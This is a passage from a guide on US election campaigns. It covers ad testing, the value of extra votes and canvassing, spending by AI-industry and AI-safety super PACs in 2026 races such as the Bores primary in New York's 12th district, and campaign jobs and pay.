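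The differences between advertisements are more useful to a campaign than the averages. The standard deviation of their true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, after a correction in the errata, and 0.5 points in down-ballot races in 2020. In those races, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average was about 40 to 60 per cent more persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which advertisements would be good. Whether an advertisement was negative, gave facts, stirred anger or featured ordinary people explained little of the variation, and some features that seemed to work in 2018 failed in 2020. In their simulations, a campaign did best by spending more than a tenth of its media budget on testing.

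Professional experience doesn't seem to replace testing. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of political professionals and the general public about 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The messages were about issues, not candidates, so the result may not fully apply to a campaign for office, but it gives a newcomer who wants to test messages some grounds for questioning a consultant's instincts. After 78,000 Vote Forward volunteers wrote nearly 10 million letters to voters in 2024, the group's executive director said that campaign groups had "collectively got a lot wrong" and called for more rigorous experiments.

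None of these studies measures the effect of a campaign's largest decisions. Kalla and Broockman say their results do not cover a candidate's qualities, positions or overall message. 80,000 Hours thinks such decisions can determine the result and points to Kamala Harris, who began the race for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination among the favourites and dropped out before anyone had voted. Most observers blamed her strategy and staff. They may be right, but there is no way to test how she would have done with a better campaign, and observers tend to blame the staff of any candidate who loses.

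### What an extra vote is worth

Suppose the best available forecast is that a candidate will finish m votes ahead of the main rival, or behind if m is negative. Forecasts are often wrong, so suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around m with standard deviation s. The result then falls within s votes of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The candidate's win probability is Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

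If a campaign adds v votes to the margin, the win probability becomes Φ((m + v)/s). When v is small compared with s, the increase is approximately

v × φ(m/s) / s

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That height is 0.399 in the middle and 0.242 one standard deviation away. In an even race with s = 10,000, an extra 250 votes add 250 × 0.399 / 10,000, or about 1 percentage point. If the forecast has the candidate losing by 10,000 votes, the same 250 add about 0.6 points. The formula works because the extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than 250, and it estimates the chance of that.

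The table shows how many percentage points 250 extra votes of margin add to the win probability. The figures also apply to a candidate who is ahead by the same amount.

| Expected result | s = 5,000 | s = 10,000 | s = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 votes behind | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20,000 votes behind | Less than 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In a close race, extra votes matter most when s is small, which tends to be where few people vote. In a governor's race with s = 200,000, the same 250 votes would raise the chance of winning by at most 0.05 percentage points. Uncertainty makes working for an underdog more worthwhile, because the forecast may be badly wrong. A campaign can't observe s for a single race but can estimate it from how far off polls were in similar elections, though many primaries have few or no polls.

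Campaigns also need to count votes consistently. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed home adds one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches from the main rival adds two, because the rival also loses one.

By this measure, a good decision about advertising can be worth more than a great deal of canvassing. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million on advertisements and gains a vote for every $200, or 5,000 votes. If testing leads it to an advertisement 40 per cent more persuasive than the one it would have used, it gains another 2,000 votes, which few volunteers could add on their own. If each counts as one vote of margin, they raise the chance of winning an even race with s = 10,000 by nearly 8 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because tests are imperfect and survey results may not carry over fully to television.

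### One volunteer's estimates

In June 2026, a volunteer who had canvassed for Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district published an estimate that good canvassing gains about a third of a vote an hour and weaker canvassing a tenth. The volunteer thought 250 more votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. At those rates, that would take about 750 hours of good canvassing (19 weeks of full-time work) or 2,500 hours of weaker canvassing.

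The value of 250 votes matches the formula for an even race with s = 10,000. With the same s, it would have been only slightly lower, at 0.95 points, when prediction markets gave Bores about a 38 per cent chance.

Some of the volunteer's inputs come from election results and others are guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from | Closest outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% of open-seat primaries end within 100 votes | Count of past results, leaving out three states with unusual rules | Green and Gerber: margins in primary and municipal races are often under 500 votes |
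| 3 meaningful conversations an hour | Canvassers' reports | None |
| 0.1 votes per meaningful conversation | Volunteer's judgement | Kalla and Broockman: 4.5 points per contact in primaries on average, 11 in Philadelphia |
| 250 votes add 1 point | Volunteer's judgement of the race | None |
| $3,500 brings 25 votes at a campaign's launch, 4 near the end | Volunteer's judgement | Sides and colleagues: $125 to $200 a vote in general elections for governor and Senate, or 18 to 28 votes for $3,500 |

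The 2 per cent figure is the firmest of these, and it shows that primaries are sometimes close enough for a few people to matter, contrary to common belief. The count leaves out California, which had one of the closest recent contests. In the 2024 primary for the state's 16th district, two candidates tied for second place, which carried a spot in the general election, and a recount separated them by five votes.

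A candidate can win or lose by 100 votes or fewer, so a group that backs one of the top two candidates and adds 100 votes would turn a defeat into a win in only about 1 per cent of such primaries. The average also may not fit a particular race. In an even race with s = 10,000, the chance of finishing within 100 votes is about 0.8 per cent. The average is higher, probably because many of the primaries in the count drew far fewer voters than one in Manhattan.

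The estimate of 0.1 votes per conversation is much less secure. The volunteer asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded, got answers that came to about one an hour, and cut that to a third or less. The canvassers were judging from the conversation itself. One talked for ten minutes with a woman who disliked what she had heard about Bores's past job at the data company Palantir, and estimated that her chance of voting for him had risen from 10 to 60 per cent, but she may just have been polite. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem in Philadelphia by surveying voters a week later and comparing them with people who had heard a placebo message.

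The experiments allow a rough check. Suppose a canvasser reaches five voters an hour before a primary, and half of them go on to vote. With Kalla and Broockman's average effect of 4.5 points, an hour's work changes about 0.11 votes. That adds between 0.11 and 0.23 to the margin, depending on how many of those voters would otherwise have backed the main rival. The Philadelphia result would more than double these figures. Turnout work has a similar effect, and the evidence for it is better. If each conversation raises a supporter's chance of voting by 4.6 points, five conversations add 0.23 votes. If only 70 per cent of the people reached are supporters, the net gain falls to 0.09.

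So the volunteer's range of a tenth to a third of a vote an hour is plausible for a primary, though the top of it is somewhat optimistic for an average canvasser. The estimate doesn't apply to general elections. If canvassing there persuades one voter in 800, a canvasser who reaches five people an hour would need 160 hours to change one vote. Reminding supporters to vote would add about 0.15 votes an hour at the same pace, so canvassers in a general election should spend nearly all their time on reminders.

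Bores's defeat is weak evidence about whether the estimates were right, because he could have lost even if volunteers had added 3,000 votes. Before the vote, the volunteer had predicted that people would judge the effort by its result.

### How soon canvassing runs out

The volunteer also argued that returns to canvassing hardly diminish. The district has about a thousand blocks, and a campaign could place one canvasser on every twentieth block without residents getting tired of them. That would take 50 people at a time, or about 100 with breaks. Canvassers sent to less promising street corners were getting almost as many votes an hour as most of the others.

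A former volunteer for the Australian Greens disagreed. In inner-city Brisbane, the party's data suggested that fewer than 100 volunteers were enough to reach the point where more canvassing had no effect. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so canvassers there can't gain votes by getting supporters to the polls, and they would reach that point sooner than in the United States. Neither volunteer had a control group.

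The experiments give some support to each side. Kalla and Broockman found that the vast majority of voters in the competitive races they studied had received no other home visit aimed at persuading them. But Mann and Haenschen cite experiments in which repeated contact with the same voter brought smaller and smaller gains. They also found that canvassing raised turnout by a third less in busy November elections, partly because other groups were contacting the same people.

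A few dozen volunteers are unlikely to reach that limit, but the group in the volunteer's most ambitious example probably would. In that example, 100 people canvass eight hours a day for two weeks, or 11,200 hours, and gain about 3,400 votes at 0.3 an hour. By the formula, this adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of winning. But at three meaningful conversations an hour, the group would have nearly 34,000 conversations, equal to more than a third of the electorate if 90,000 people voted in the primary. Long before then, canvassers would be meeting people who had already talked to a colleague or made up their minds. The group might gain 0.3 votes an hour for the first few thousand hours, but would probably gain fewer in the last few thousand.

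### The Iowa Senate primary

The volunteer's most striking example of money changing a result is the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa, between the state legislators Zach Wahls and Josh Turek. Wahls led the polls by about 15 points. A super PAC then spent about $10 million supporting Turek, and over the same period Turek moved to a lead of about 20 points. He won by about 25. The volunteer knew of no other dramatic change in the race and inferred that the spending had decided the outcome by shifting the margin by about 75,000 votes, at roughly $130 each.

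A poll taken early in a primary is a poor guide to what would have happened without the spending. Many voters don't yet know the candidates and may name the one they recognise. Wahls's lead could have shrunk as people started paying attention. Turek's own campaign, endorsements and news coverage may have won him votes during the same weeks. The super PAC's donors may also have chosen Turek because they had reason to think he was gaining, in which case some of his later rise would have happened anyway.

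The super PAC decided the race if its spending accounts for more than 25 points of the 40-point swing, because Turek won by 25. The volunteer's more cautious estimate, which allows for other causes, is $200 per vote of margin, so $10 million would buy 50,000 votes. The 40-point swing was worth 75,000 votes, which implies that about 190,000 people voted, so 50,000 votes come to about 27 points. By this estimate, the spending only just changed the winner. If each vote cost $220, Turek would have won without it.

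The $200 figure is close to the cost per vote in the Senate races that Sides and colleagues studied, but those were general elections. About 1.2 million Iowans vote in a midterm general election, roughly six times as many as in this primary. To gain votes at the same cost, the advertisements would have had to be about six times as persuasive per voter. That is possible, because primary voters are probably easier to persuade. The spending probably moved many votes and may have elected Turek, but we can't tell how many from a rise in the polls. The border method would be a better test. If Turek did much better in counties where more of the super PAC's advertisements aired than in similar counties just across a television-market border, the volunteer's explanation would be far more convincing.

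## How AI industry and AI safety money affects candidates

In 2026, two networks of super PACs chose which candidates to help or attack based mainly on the candidates' positions on AI. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs of all kinds at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

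### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the AI industry back. Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that its super PACs raised, by the count in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks technology money in politics. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The higher figure may include pledges, or money raised by its nonprofit arm, which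 doesn't have to name its donors.

The network spends on Democratic races through a committee called Think Big and on Republican races through American Mission. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres. The network's main aim is a single federal framework that would pre-empt stricter state laws.

Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Its leaders are Brad Carson, the president of ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

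Anthropic is the best-known donor to the nonprofit Public First Action. In February it announced a first gift of $20 million and said the group would oppose pre-emption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, and would support transparency rules for the most powerful models and export controls on AI chips (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

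Anthropic's employees gave the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action moved nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June. If the restriction on Anthropic's gifts held, the money came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. But a large gift for public education lets a nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections, and few voters will follow the accounting. Critics say that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. The company replies that it is asking for more scrutiny of firms like itself.

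### The primary in New York's 12th district

Jerry Nadler's retirement opened a safe Manhattan seat, with more than six Democrats for every Republican. Alex Bores entered the race in October 2025. On 17 November, Leading the Future named him its first target because of his work on the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The network's leaders called the law "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI (Newsio, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*, 2025). Three weeks later, the network promised to spend at least $10 million. Bores wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him (The Nation, *Alex Bores*, 2026).

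An early advertisement said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Other attacks focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, which was awkward to explain to Manhattan Democrats because immigration officers use the company's software. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers. A single-issue super PAC doesn't need to persuade voters on its issue and can use whatever attack is most likely to make the candidate lose.

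Rivals also attacked Bores for being too close to the AI industry. In a June debate, Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, said Bores was "in the pocket of big tech" because Public First was spending millions to support him. Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, said he could handle AI regulation better because no big AI company was backing him. Bores answered that he had passed a strong AI safety law over the objections of the industry and the president. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* reported these exchanges just before the vote.

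Lasher had worked for Nadler and for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Both endorsed him, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, and Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him. Lasher was not an ally of Leading the Future. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35 and Schlossberg's 11, with nearly all the votes counted (City & State, *Micah takes Manhattan*, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take cues from either. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

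Published totals for the race differ mostly because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted only the two main networks on the night of the vote. Others added smaller super PACs that favoured AI safety, including one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

| Count | Date | Scope | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
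| NOTUS | 23 June 2026 | The two main networks | About $13 million | About $8 million |
| City & State, citing Politico | Late June 2026 | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's; Think Big | About $18 million | About $8 million |
| Rogelberg | 26 June 2026 | All super PACs favouring AI safety; Leading the Future | $19 million | $8 million |
| Citation Needed | 22 October 2026 for Public First, early December for Leading the Future | Each network's own committees | $13.2 million | $8.2 million |
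| Sataua | 4 November 2026 | The two main networks | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million |

The best estimate for Public First alone is probably about $13 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reviewed federal records in October and found that the two networks together had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which nearly matches Citation Needed's figures. On primary night, Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, put all outside spending at more than $39 million. On the widest count, outside groups spent almost equally on the two sides, with about $19 million to help Bores and about $18 million to attack him or promote Lasher.

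### Did the attack defeat Bores?

Leading the Future's $8 million attack could easily have accounted for Lasher's four-point lead, even if the advertising was very inefficient. If 90,000 people voted, the lead was about 3,600 votes. The group spent roughly $2,200 for each of those votes, 11 times the cost per vote that the Bores volunteer assumed for the Senate primary in Iowa. Bloomberg's $10 million could also have accounted for the lead, and it attracted much less attention although it was the larger sum.

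Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that the attack had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Michigan Public also suggested, the day before the vote, that the advertisements had mainly raised his profile. But Calvin was an ally of the cause, and many candidates rise from single digits once voters start paying attention.

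The full effect of the attack includes the response to it. If Leading the Future had left Bores alone, Public First might have spent far less on him, and journalists would have written less about him. The extra money and attention may have left him better off than he would have been in a quiet race, but nobody can tell from the result. Lasher was the favourite in any case, according to Rogelberg.

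Before the vote, Carson said that a very narrow loss would prove there was political support for regulating AI, but also warned against reading too much into one race. The warning is more convincing, because a four-point loss by a candidate with $19 million of outside help is weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

The attack achieved little on policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and the race went to Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, instead of the act's author. The industry may still benefit if Lasher votes for AI safety bills but leaves others to write them.

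### How the money is meant to work beyond one race

Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR before the primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the networks mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat.

Leading the Future took this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a large fund, then spent it to oppose politicians who wanted strict crypto rules and support friendly ones from both parties. In 2024 it took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio.

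Such a threat can work even if the fund rarely attacks anyone. Suppose a state senator thinks that sponsoring an AI safety bill carries a 5 per cent chance of an attack, and that an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her chance by only one point on average, but few of her voters would notice if she dropped the bill, so she might drop it if she is cautious. The fund can frighten hundreds of legislators with the same money, because it has to spend only on the few it attacks. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against candidates over the whole election cycle, essentially all of it against Bores.

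Public First wants to remove that fear. Carson told supporters in June that no elected official would "stand alone" after backing AI safeguards. If legislators believe Public First will match any attack, the senator might expect to lose five points instead of 20, which would make the bill much easier to sponsor.

The networks also reward allies. Leading the Future's heads wrote that candidates who understood what was at stake in AI "can expect us to help elevate that message", NOTUS reported. The network spent about $1 million each supporting Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, two incumbent House Democrats from New York. Another group, backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help.

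Backing candidates who are sure to win also makes a network look powerful. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, slightly better than chance. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side. In Ohio, Brown ran again and won despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him.

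White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November elections weakened that fear. The same could happen to AI money. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill, but he campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate the same week Bores lost. Members of Congress also kept proposing AI safety rules through the summer and autumn. These examples can't show that deterrence failed, because its effects would mostly be bills that nobody wrote and candidates who never ran, which are hard to observe.

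### The results in November

After New York, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The focus on safe seats partly followed Fairshake's tactic of backing sure winners. Sledge's sources thought the industry had also noticed its own unpopularity.

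The table combines figures for the best-known competitive races from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went into primaries.

| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) won, 51.1 to 46.7 |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Sam Forstag (Democrat) won |
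| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Don Davis (Democrat) won |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Shomari Figures (Democrat) won |
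| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts beat an independent, 50.3 to 43.7 |

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but several Republicans it backed also lost. Leading the Future's candidate won the Florida race, the only one in the table where the two networks took opposite sides.

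Party explains these results better than AI money does. Wherever a Democrat ran, the Democrat won, whichever network was involved. Zimmermann (*Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026) interprets the Democratic wave as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Big spenders with no particular interest in AI rules also did badly. Gioino (*‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's choice in Texas lost, as did two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

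The industry spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so Graham's defeat was a very large swing. If about 1.7 million people voted, as in the 2022 midterm, Andrews won by roughly 75,000 votes. Sides and colleagues estimated that advertising in Senate races costs an average of $200 per vote gained. At that rate, the industry's $4.8 million would have brought Graham about 24,000 votes, too few to change the result.

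The money may also have hurt Graham. One of the committees supporting her existed to promote data centres, and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Voters were angry about data centres that year. Stan reports that they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Comparing Graham's result with those of other Republicans on the same ballot would help to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. If she did several points worse, especially in counties with a planned data centre, the money and the nickname probably lost her votes. If she did about as well, the wave is enough to explain her result.

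Anger about data centres is also different from concern about AI risk. People who object to higher electricity bills or to a huge building may have no opinion on testing models for dangerous abilities. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A candidate who took the ballot measures as support for AI safety rules would be reading too much into them.

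### What this means for a candidate known for AI safety

First-time candidates usually struggle to get noticed, and an attack from the AI industry can bring them attention. Carson said AI had made Bores "a national star", and Bores himself called Leading the Future's spending a credential. But few candidates can count on this. Bores had written a major law, was running in a city full of journalists, and was the first target. The tenth candidate whom an AI super PAC attacks will get much less coverage, and most of it will be about AI, which few voters rank as their top issue.

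Money from the AI safety side is similarly uneven. Public First had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by late October, more than half of it on Bores. The other 13 races averaged less than $800,000 each, which is still a large sum in a House primary. Someone planning a campaign would be wise to budget as if they will get none of this money.

Attacks can be about anything in a candidate's past. Former employees of AI companies can expect questions about military contracts, layoffs, share options and whatever their old employer has done since they left. Bores had to answer questions about Palantir in a race where he wanted to talk about AI. Candidates for state office may face similar attacks, since Meta is funding super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both back one focused on California's legislature.

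The charge of being one company's candidate may be the hardest to escape. Public First wanted to help Bores, but its link to Anthropic let his rivals say that he was the one with industry backing. Carrick Flynn had a similar problem in Oregon in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's millions became the main story of the primary. The charge can also hurt candidates the industry supports. In April, advocacy groups urged Democrats to reject support from Leading the Future.

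Candidates can't legally stop a super PAC from helping them, though they can publicly ask it to stay out. They can refuse direct contributions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic set up a PAC in April 2026, funded by voluntary donations from its employees. A contribution from that PAC would bring a candidate a few thousand dollars and put the company's name in their public filings, so it is probably not worth accepting for someone running on AI safety. If a candidate is accused of serving Anthropic, supporting at least one rule the company opposes would be a better answer than any statement of independence. Many small donations from the district would also help, but the candidate has to start collecting them well before the first super PAC advertisement appears.

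## Jobs on campaigns and in the organisations around them

A House campaign often has fewer than ten staff in a primary, and it has to rely on them to respond when a super PAC attacks its candidate. 80,000 Hours lists eight common departments: field, digital, communications, finance, data, research, political and voter protection. Political staff seek endorsements and keep in touch with local groups. Voter protection staff, many of them lawyers, deal with problems such as long queues and wrongly rejected ballots. On a small campaign, one person may cover three or four of these departments.

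### Who does what

| Role | A typical week | Decisions they control | What those decisions can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign manager | Checks cash and progress, settles disputes, talks to the candidate and consultants | Budget, hiring, the candidate's calendar | How much money remains for the last weeks |
| Finance director | Sits with the candidate during donor calls, plans events, chases pledges | Whom the candidate calls and how much to ask for | Money raised per hour of the candidate's time |
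| Field director | Recruits and trains volunteers, runs canvasses | Which streets to visit, and when | How many supporters vote, and how many undecided voters hear from the campaign |
| Communications director | Drafts statements, answers reporters, prepares the candidate for debates | Which stories to promote and which attacks to answer | What voters first learn about the candidate |
| Digital director | Sends emails and texts, runs social media, buys online advertisements | Wording, timing and audience | Small donations and volunteer sign-ups |
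| Data director | Updates the voter list, reports progress | Which voters the campaign contacts | How much effort goes to people who won't vote |
| Research director | Reads old votes, interviews and court records | Which claims are safe to make | Whether an attack takes the campaign by surprise |

Finance directors can have a large effect because the candidate's time is scarce. If a candidate spends 20 hours a week calling potential donors and one person an hour gives $500, the campaign raises $10,000 a week. If the finance director then drops people who never give from the call list and adds the candidate's former colleagues, perhaps two people an hour will give $500. Over 30 weeks, the campaign would raise an extra $300,000.

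Data and field directors can make a similar improvement without new volunteers. If 40 per cent of the people on a canvassing list never vote in primaries, canvassers who skip them can have two-thirds more useful conversations in the same time.

A good researcher starts by investigating the campaign's own candidate. Opponents used Carrick Flynn's voting record and Alex Bores's job at Palantir against them, and a researcher could have found both beforehand. If a researcher finds such things before the candidate announces, the candidate has months to prepare an answer or can decide not to run.

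### A state legislative race and a Senate race

In a state legislative race, the campaign manager may be the only paid employee. In one week she might write a leaflet, train six volunteers, file a finance report and drive the candidate to a union meeting. A volunteer who turns up reliably for a month can end up running the canvass because nobody else has time.

A Senate campaign in a competitive state may employ a hundred or more people and spend tens of millions of dollars. A new organiser there typically covers a few towns, has weekly targets for calls and volunteer shifts, and follows a script someone else wrote. The organiser often works for a "coordinated" campaign, which supports all of a party's statewide candidates.

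One person has far more influence over the result in the smaller race. Suppose a good organiser adds 250 votes to the margin in an even race. If forecasts for a state legislative primary typically miss by 1,000 votes, those 250 votes raise the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. If forecasts for the Senate race typically miss by 100,000, the same votes raise it by about 0.1 points. The Senate seat would have to matter a hundred times as much for the two jobs to be equally valuable. The Senate job does offer more experienced colleagues and more contacts in Washington. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who do well on a small campaign can often get a senior job on a larger one in the next cycle.

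### Employers that outlast an election

Each party has one committee for House races and another for Senate races. The committees' staff recruit candidates, advise campaigns and decide which races get the party's money, so one person's analysis can affect dozens of seats. But the committees exist to win a majority, so a nominee's views on AI will rarely affect their decisions. The national committees, the DNC and the RNC, mainly raise money for their parties.

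Super PACs can choose races by issue, as Leading the Future and Public First do. They tend to have small staffs and large budgets, and they buy most of their advertising through outside firms. The ban on coordination also restricts people who change jobs. If a staffer leaves a campaign and, within 120 days, uses inside knowledge of its plans to help a super PAC advertise in the same race, that advertising can be illegal.

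Advocacy nonprofits can lobby all year, and can support candidates as long as elections are not their main activity. They probably suit people who want to work specifically on AI, because the work continues between elections. Polling and data firms employ analysts who design surveys, predict turnout and test advertisements for many campaigns at once, so a better method can help every client.

Consultancies plan strategy, make advertisements and send mail. The political scientists Martin and Peskowitz confirmed in *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants* that most work for only one party. They also found that the best consultants generally don't work on the closest races, where they would help the most. A skilled person willing to join a close race may therefore face less competition than they expect.

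### Consultants who earn a commission

A consultant who takes a percentage of the advertising budget earns more when the client buys more advertising, even if canvassing would win more votes for the same money. First-time candidates have little experience with which to judge a consultant's advice. A survey cited in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) found that 54 per cent of consultants often charged a percentage of spending and 44 per cent often charged a flat fee.

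Martin and Peskowitz compared what congressional campaigns paid 297 media firms in the 2010, 2012 and 2014 elections with the estimated cost of airing their television advertisements. For each extra dollar of airtime, candidates paid the firms $1.41 to $1.44, while PACs and super PACs paid $2.51 to $2.69. At those rates, $10 million would buy a candidate about $7 million of airtime and a super PAC about $4 million.

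The difference also covers staff and production, so it is not all profit. The airtime data leave out cable television, so some of the apparent markup may be cable advertising. But production should cost candidates and PACs about the same, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. Martin and Peskowitz think PAC leaders watch their spending less closely, and note that some PAC strategists have a financial stake in the firms they hire.

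Newcomers also paid more than experienced candidates. By one estimate, the markup fell by about 38 per cent once a candidate had run before. Republicans paid roughly 30 cents more per dollar of airtime than Democrats, perhaps because few conservatives work in consulting, which leaves Republican firms with less competition.

These figures are more than a decade old, and campaigns now do much more of their advertising online, but any firm paid by commission has the same incentive. Almost every campaign still needs a firm to make and place its television advertisements, but the manager can ask for a flat fee and get several quotes. Someone who earns nothing from advertising should decide how to divide the budget between advertising and canvassing.

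### Pay, hours and burnout

Campaign staff earn less than people who do similar work for permanent organisations. The best recent figures come from a July 2026 survey of 427 political professionals by the Center for Campaign Innovation, a conservative group, and Republican Jobs, a recruitment agency. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Political Work Became a Career. Campaigns Haven’t Gotten the Memo*, the median campaign staffer earned between $60,000 and $80,000 a year. The median at party committees, PACs and consulting firms was between $80,000 and $100,000. Only 21 per cent of campaign staff had health insurance through their job, compared with 84 per cent of staff at the permanent organisations.

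Newcomers should expect to earn less than these medians. The respondents chose to take part, and 77 per cent had worked in politics for at least four years. Field staff earned the least, and 74 per cent of them made under $80,000. Soon after the 2020 election, entry-level campaign jobs paid about $3,500 a month.

Many organisers start between spring and late summer and finish within days of the November election. A six-month job at $3,500 a month pays $21,000. Weeks of 60 to 80 hours are common near the end, and a 70-hour week at that salary pays less than $12 an hour.

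The gaps between campaigns can be as difficult as the campaigns. Campaigns & Elections' *'They Want Stability'* reported an earlier survey of 246 Republican political workers, in which 17 per cent were out of work and looking for a job. Some respondents said that personal connections counted for more than skill. Eric Wilson, who runs the Center for Campaign Innovation, said that people whose candidates keep losing can gain experience without moving up.

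Evidence on staff turnover is mixed. In the July survey, 81 per cent planned to stay in politics for the long term. But The Nation's *As the World Burns, Organizers Are Burning Out* cites a poll by the progressive training group re:power in which only 32 per cent of organisers expected still to be organising in five years. The July survey covered experienced professionals, which leaves out those who have already quit, while the re:power poll covered organisers, who have some of the hardest jobs. *Fired Up, Burnt Out*, a thesis on progressive campaign workers, describes people who valued the excitement and sense of purpose but found the work all-consuming and unstable. Some left, and others joined unions.

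Unions are a fairly new response, and so far mostly a Democratic one. Campaign workers formed the Campaign Workers Guild in 2018, and Bernie Sanders's 2020 campaign became the first presidential campaign whose staff unionised, according to Splinter's *America's Overworked and Underpaid Campaign Staffers Are Unionizing*. Wilson said none of the Republicans in the earlier survey mentioned unions.

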